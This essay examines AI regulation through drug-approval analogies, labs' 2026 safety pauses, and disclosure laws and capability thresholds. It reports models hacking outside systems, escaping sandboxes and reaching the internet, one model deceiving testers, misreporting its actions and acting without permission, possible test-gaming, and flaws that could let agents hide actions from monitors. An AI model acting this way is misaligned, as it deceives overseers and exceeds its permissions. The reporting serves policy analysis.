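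Firms also change their plans to stay below a regulatory threshold. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines French labour rules, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size, and firms there respond less to new demand, because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimates that this reduces innovation across the French economy by more than 5 per cent.

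The lost innovation is mainly small improvements. A firm with 49 employees won't take on the extra rules for a slightly better product, but it may do so for a breakthrough that would make it much larger. Labour rules differ greatly from safety approval, but the same reasoning applies to any threshold. A developer whose next model would only just cross a limit on computing power might train a smaller one and find a profitable business in efficient, limited tools. A developer that expected an enormous return from superintelligence would have much less reason to stop at the limit, unless the rule also let the regulator refuse permission.

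### Conditions that made drug approval workable

The drug record's relevance to AI depends on whether a regulator could run a similar approval system for it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that let approval rules work for drugs and finds that frontier AI meets several of them poorly.

Drug regulators judge a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so they can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. A general AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. Requiring one for every change would keep developers waiting constantly, but if few changes required one, the approved model might soon have little in common with the one in use. A narrow system can change too, but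 its fixed purpose makes it easier to tell whether the old tests still apply.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to measure. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have long experience of detecting the damage and estimating how likely it is. Nobody has a comparable list of harms to check for in general models, whose worst possible harms have never occurred. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

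More testing alone wouldn't solve this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Few drug companies could afford a trial with that many patients, but an AI developer can run 30,000 simulations cheaply. But the result holds only if the simulations resemble real use. The developer of a scan reader can take test cases from real hospitals, but there is no way to collect a representative sample of situations in which an AI might try to overthrow a government.

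The FDA can wait for trial results partly because an unapproved drug does little harm. A drug that fails its trials isn't sold, and few people would try to steal it. An unreleased AI model can do harm while its developer tests or uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. A thief who copied the model's weights could also run it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before starting a large training run or operating a large data centre. The FDA's oversight of drug trials is a partial precedent for such early approval.

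A regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing and judge it. Drug companies register their trials, and the FDA learns the results at about the same time as they do. Doctors and insurers help to enforce the rules, because they mostly prescribe and pay for approved products. Even so, enforcement is incomplete. For the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 31 per cent of the promised follow-up studies five years later. Over 60,000 government examiners supervise American banks. AI developers keep many details of their models secret, and some don't record all their tests.

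AI suits approval fairly well in two respects. First, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and a regulator could learn of large training runs from the companies that supply the chips. Second, drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA because they earn most from their newest products and will need its approval again. Frontier developers also depend on their newest models, so a regulator that could refuse the next one would have power over them. It would have less power if developers could move to countries with easier rules, or if cheaper training let many small groups build dangerous models.

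Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. In 1906 the US government could only remove harmful drugs after companies had sold them, and it gained the power to refuse them beforehand in the 1930s. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States but moved closer to the American ones, so competition between countries doesn't always lead to lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as duties to report tests and incidents, and learning from them. They acknowledge that this could fail if people can't recover from the first serious accident.

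If a regulator applied the drug model to AI today, narrow systems with a clear purpose would meet its conditions much more easily than general agents. The effect on what developers built would depend on how the regulator treated systems it couldn't judge. If it rejected them, developers would have a reason to move toward narrow systems, much as drug companies moved toward treatments for cancers with short trials. If it approved them using whatever tests were available, developers could keep building general models and concentrate on passing those tests.

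## What developers did when safety concerns held back a model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed or restricted their most capable general models because of safety concerns. Their actions are the most direct evidence of how AI developers adapt when they can't train, use or sell a model as planned. The companies themselves made all the decisions in the table below.

Some of these decisions affected training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which takes a lot of computing power. Then, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for good results.

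| Company and model | What the company held back | For how long | General models it could still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | February to June | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| OpenAI, its latest models | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cybersecurity abilities | From its launch in September, with access widening in stages | Astra without those abilities |
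| OpenAI, its most capable models | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools | 11 days, to 1 October | Astra and older models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Cancelled | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, its next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, each new frontier model | Use in research on more capable successors | 14 days | Models already on sale |

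### One model with different levels of access

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but said it was too dangerous for the public. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day, so keeping a model off the market doesn't guarantee that only approved people can use it. In June, Anthropic began selling one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. It could then earn money from a very capable general model while restricting some customers more than others.

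Blocking a general model's dangerous uses is usually much cheaper for a developer than building a narrower model. If advanced cybersecurity work brought in 5 per cent of the model's revenue, a developer that blocked it would keep the other 95 per cent, less any revenue lost from customers who left because the filters also interrupted harmless work. If the developer instead trained a new model that could only do accounting, it would have to pay for more training and would give up most of its market.

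OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. The rating meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate test, it broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

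OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then put the model on sale with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Vetted security teams would get a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests, according to The Next Web (2026). These customers would use the same general model as everyone else, with different permissions.

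For ordinary customers, OpenAI relied on training Astra to refuse dangerous requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Because some attempts still succeeded, OpenAI also monitors conversations and restricts accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI added monitors that can stop Astra if it seems to be doing something its user hasn't authorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before Astra continues. The company admits that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. The checks are a small step toward tool AI because they give people somewhat more control over a general agent, but they don't make the model narrower.

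The restrictions don't seem to have made Astra hard to sell. OpenAI soon offered it on all its main paid plans. About a week after the launch, heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

### Pauses in training and internal use

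OpenAI also held back a model that wasn't on sale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an experimental model designed to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI took broader action after its agents hacked Hugging Face that month. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs then resumed, but OpenAI delayed the largest planned run until 28 August. It moved safety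 and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so work on making the models more capable was delayed longer.

The new safeguards increased the computing power needed for training. Detectors now check every piece of text that a powerful model produces during the training and tests they cover. More capable AI systems investigate anything suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI accepted this increase and kept training general models, as the approval game would predict, where compliance costs alone had to be very high before firms switched to tools.

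OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists the test alongside stronger isolation and monitoring. The requirement applies to internal use, which most existing laws don't cover, but OpenAI can change or drop it.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training was supposed to have no internet access but found a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI took much longer to stop the run than its August procedure allowed.

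OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all internal use of them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some broke out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. The pause changed where and how OpenAI trained its general models, but OpenAI went back to training the same kind of model.

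### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, but it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that the model wouldn't go on sale, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often introduced new products.

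OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. But it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence, which customers want, against the risk of unauthorised actions.

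The type of danger probably explains why OpenAI didn't just restrict this model too. A developer can choose its customers carefully if the danger is mainly criminal misuse, but a model that exceeds its permissions can cause trouble for careful customers as well. OpenAI might have offered a version that couldn't use tools, but GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to do complex work with little human help.

This case gives some support to the idea that safety concerns favour controllable AI. OpenAI had a model that was better at working alone but chose not to sell it because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. However, OpenAI responded by working on the alignment of general models, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol, another general model. Customers who wanted an AI system to write software could still buy one from OpenAI.

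### Anthropic's waiting periods

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it had already paid to train the model, while Anthropic delayed its next model before the most expensive stage of training had begun. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards still weren't ready. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

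Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research aimed at making later models more capable, but staff may still use it for alignment, security and safety research. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by keeping a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

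The effect of the 14-day rule depends on how often new models arrive. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every four months, the rule would keep the newest one out of this research for a little over a tenth of the time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would raise that to between half and three-quarters of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so progress would slow by less than these fractions.

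At about the same time as it held back training, Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones while it improved its filters against misuse. Customers could still buy its existing models.

When Anthropic made these decisions, its promises were weaker than they had once been. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model became dangerous enough to need extra safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic had to take temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei delayed the launch even though he was about to close an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After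 almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to delay painful because of pressure from competitors.

The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, makes Anthropic's duty to pause depend on its lead over competitors. If it has a significant lead, Anthropic must delay development and release as needed until it has a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up the lead. Without such a lead, Anthropic no longer promises to stop. The change reflects the pressure on a firm that holds back alone in the two-firm game. It also means Anthropic could proceed with a dangerous model when a rival is close behind, which is when both companies have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

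The Mythos delay began in the same month as the new policy. Anthropic believed it was several months ahead, so waiting was consistent with both the old and new rules. But leads of that size may be unusual. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy would often require only a short pause, or none.

### What rivals did during the pauses

Anthropic didn't pause when OpenAI did in August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* described this as a public split between the companies. Less than a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

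Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training for the second time. This gave OpenAI's customers a new alternative while the company's most capable research models were idle. OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Several of those rivals had safety failures of their own. On 18 September, Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In his September essay, Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident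 had happened to it.

OpenAI has complained that it has to make decisions like the September pause without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. To make its progress easier to compare, OpenAI decided to publish figures on how its models improve at predicting text, although it considers them commercially sensitive. This could help with the problem of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh identified, but only if rivals published comparable figures and trusted OpenAI's.

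### Whether the pauses were real and costly

Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's latest delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic's stock-market filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But it objects that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk before its shares were listed and as leadership in safety afterwards.

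The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A project to make a model more honest, for example, might also make it more useful. The outside evaluators Amodei has proposed could verify such commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported on how fast its models were improving. Evaluators could also inspect records of which projects had used a new model, but Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check the wait or publish the results.

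Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review is better than the company's word alone, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI solved the problems it had paused to solve.

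Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic lost little, because it kept releasing products. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are good evidence that the pauses didn't interrupt its current business, but they can't show that the pretraining delay was harmless, because a model that starts training in January instead of November would affect sales in 2027. A six-week delay would also use up about half the lead of a developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival.

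The companies say they have made substantial sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In October he wrote that by holding back Mythos, the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had also paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. None of these statements includes a figure for lost sales.

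The only estimate in dollars covers just the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's computing bill. The estimate leaves out staff time, delayed research and the continuing cost of monitoring, which are likely to matter more.

Anthropic's share price is also a poor measure of the cost. It rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. But the company joined some of MSCI's global share indexes at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares, which can push up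 the price.

Joining an index doesn't always have this effect. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 (The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*, 2026). Anthropic's shares had also been volatile before the announcement, falling below their $83 offer price the previous week. Investors didn't panic at the news of a delay, but we can't tell from the price whether they welcomed it.

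### Why nobody switched to narrower models

In all these cases, the developer restricted a general model, delayed it or sold another general model. No developer announced a narrow system as a replacement. The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's work on cybersecurity models. OpenAI put these models under the same strict security as Astra, because a model that specialises in a dangerous field can be more dangerous than a general one. Giving them to a few trusted defenders is another way to limit access.

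General models can also do work that might otherwise require a specialised system. In October, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks in fields including chemistry and number theory, Business Standard reported. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, without human help between rounds.

The delays were also too short to make a change of business worthwhile. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and even Mythos was on hold for only about four months. A company that expects to resume in two weeks won't redesign its products, hire new specialists and find different customers. Such short pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if it expected a regulator to refuse its general models for years.

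The companies could also end these pauses whenever they chose. They set the tests, judged the results and could weigh the delay against what their rivals were doing. Under a binding rule, an outside authority would make those decisions and could apply the same rule to every developer. Voluntary pauses can't show whether a company would then wait longer because its rivals had to wait too, or look for a product that didn't need approval.

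Two government interventions in 2026 came closer to a binding rule. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. Officials later decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Even under government orders, both companies kept their general models and changed when they sold them or who could use them. But the government acted with few published rules, and neither company had to prove that its model would stay under human control.

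## AI laws in force and proposed, and the products they favour

By December 2026 several governments had passed laws on general models. Most of these laws require developers to test their models and disclose the results. Amodei and OpenAI want stricter rules that would hold a model back until its safeguards were good enough, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt. Any of these measures could turn developers toward narrow systems, but only by making general models less profitable in comparison.

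### Disclosure laws and their fines

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for what it calls general-purpose models. Anyone who sells one in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training. Otherwise the Act mostly exempts research and development before a model goes on sale.

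The Commission can fine the developer of a general model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, less than the roughly $185 million a day the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The Act's heaviest fine, for practices it bans outright, is 7 per cent, which on 2025 revenue would still be less than two days' revenue at that rate. A 3 per cent fine based on 2026 revenue would be much larger, perhaps $1.5 billion, but would still equal only about 11 days of that year's average revenue.

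The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which is a stronger threat. If Europe supplied a fifth of Anthropic's sales, losing four days of those sales would cost the company more than the $138 million fine.

The duties for general-purpose models don't apply to narrow models, but the Act also has rules, which take effect later, for high-risk uses such as hiring. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to meet these rules, while the developer of a general chatbot that nobody markets for hiring won't, even if some managers use it to rank applicants. The Act can therefore make a narrow tool more expensive to sell than a general one. The Commission's guidelines also make it easier to build on someone else's general model, because a company that adapts one takes on the duties of a new provider only if the adaptation uses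 more than about a third of the computing that trained the original.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The law does not restrict what a developer may build or sell if it meets these duties and follows its own plan.

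New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's as a condition of signing. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

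*Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the risks would take, so a more detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a stricter law later. By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence, mainly because of what Mythos could do in cybersecurity.

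Fines of this size won't change what a frontier developer builds, but disclosure might if customers or courts acted on what they learned. These laws also avoid a common objection to regulation, that compliance costs protect large companies from smaller competitors. California's revenue threshold places most of the burden on companies that can easily afford it.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord carries no legal penalty. It relies on the industry to regulate itself under four layers of oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but objected that a single company could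 endanger the public by going back on its word. A signatory that keeps its promises may spend more on safety than one that doesn't, and the Accord gives it no advantage in return.

### Products that companies changed or withheld

China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, changed what companies offer. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the custom agents with human personalities that people could create in their apps. This narrowed the companies' range of products, but they still build on general models, which the rules didn't require them to change.

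In Europe, companies have mostly responded to uncertain rules by launching later. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features for iPhones, citing an EU competition law, and released them there the following spring. Meta said the same year that it wouldn't offer its next image-and-text models in the EU, because it found the regulators unpredictable. None of the three offered Europeans a specialised model instead. These companies were reacting mainly to privacy and competition law, so the cases show what firms do when they face legal delay in one region but provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act.

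US export controls made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic later restored both models and did not turn to narrower ones.

In all these cases the company could remove a feature, wait, or sell elsewhere, each of which was cheaper than building a different kind of model. Only a rule that prevented all three could show whether developers would switch to building one.

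### Amodei's five principles

Amodei first proposed a binding rule in June 2026, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A government agency or a licensed private one would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but could not block its development.

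In November he extended the idea to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess a new frontier model when it began to train it and when it began to use it internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
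- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- **Evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would work inside each company, much as supervisors do in banks.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
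- **Pacing.** Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safeguards had improved to match.

The speed limit is the most unusual of these. It would make developers wait, giving researchers time to study each model before it helped build the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's help.

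The wait reduces a new model's value for its developer's research but not its value as a product, because the developer can sell it in the meantime. A company would therefore have slightly more reason to use its chips to improve what customers buy, and slightly less to use them to automate its own research. Customers mostly buy general models, though, so the wait gives developers no particular reason to build narrow ones.

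Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a different way to slow self-improvement (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. But the frontier could still advance, because the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one, and would then face the same restriction itself. However, the rule would make being first much less valuable, and in the two-firm game that change made it possible for both firms to stick to tools. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down. He offered the rule to show that Anthropic could do so without keeping its best model for itself.

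Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier companies let the incumbents write the law and shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei's law wouldn't apply to smaller companies, so a start-up that made a narrow medical system would pay nothing to comply. The objection has more force for a company trying to reach the frontier. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 5 per cent for a challenger with revenue of $1 billion. But Anthropic spent billions of dollars on computing for research and internal use in half a year, so a challenger that couldn't find $50 million for compliance couldn't afford to compete at the frontier even without the law.

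Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. In his June essay, Amodei limited that power to the four named risks and asked for safeguards against favouritism. His November principles would give regulators more power, letting them block training as well as release and set the thresholds themselves. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that regulators would have to follow clear procedures. That would help prevent arbitrary decisions about one company, but an agency could still set a threshold that was wrong for every company.

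Developers would also have to consider state laws and lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that a compliant company should still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer could therefore face expensive claims over a model that a regulator had permitted. This would give a small advantage to narrow systems whose harms are easier to predict and insure against.

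The most common objection to slowing American developers is that China would catch up, and Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and protecting its own models from theft and copying. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. Two 90-day waits would last as long as a six-month lead, though they would delay developers by less than that because researchers could keep using the previous model. The plan therefore depends heavily on the export controls working.

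Those controls also make it harder to get China to agree to anything. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called Amodei's September plan a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. Trump rejected a slowdown too.

An American company might also move its work to another country. The EU's law already deals with part of this problem, since it applies to any general model sold in Europe, wherever the developer trained it. An American law could likewise cover any general model sold in the United States, and a developer that left would still want American customers. It would be harder to stop a company from training and using a model abroad without selling it, unless the government also tracked the chips.

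One proposal in Amodei's June essay could help narrow systems directly. He wants drug regulators to approve new treatments faster, for example by accepting computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests and by developing more surrogate endpoints. The process now takes seven or eight years. Budish and colleagues found that such delays reduce private research, so a shorter process would make a company like Isomorphic Labs more attractive to investors. The proposal would not restrict general models, and their developers would share the gains because they also sell to drug companies.

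### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Amodei leaves the choice of thresholds to a regulator. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could use to set them. Perplexity tells how well a model predicts a piece of text that it hasn't seen. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each token a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

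log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*_i,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For example, suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to the two tokens of a very short text. The logarithms are −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

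OpenAI published its scores from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measured them on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

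| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Models became far stronger in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More new abilities, of a kind that OpenAI can't predict |

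Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that their models won't exceed until developers can understand and monitor them better. They might lift the limit once they have a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could begin to make fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep up.

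OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Such a rule would reward a developer for making a very capable model's reasoning easy for people to follow. It would favour controllable general models more than narrow ones, since a developer that met the milestone could continue toward superintelligence.

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, so a cap on computing power gradually permits more capable systems. A threshold based on perplexity has an advantage here, because a model trained more efficiently would have lower perplexity even if its developer stayed just under a computing limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason, although he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

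Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. The first is that developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem in one case by using OpenAI's own test set, on which its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that other developers could report the error per byte of text instead of per token. They would still need to share a test set.

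Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator couldn't tell from a score whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Pachocki argues for using it on the grounds that new abilities have tended to follow improvements in prediction. Mowshowitz accepts that the two go together but questions how much the improvements in prediction cause the new abilities, since many things about the models were improving at the same time.

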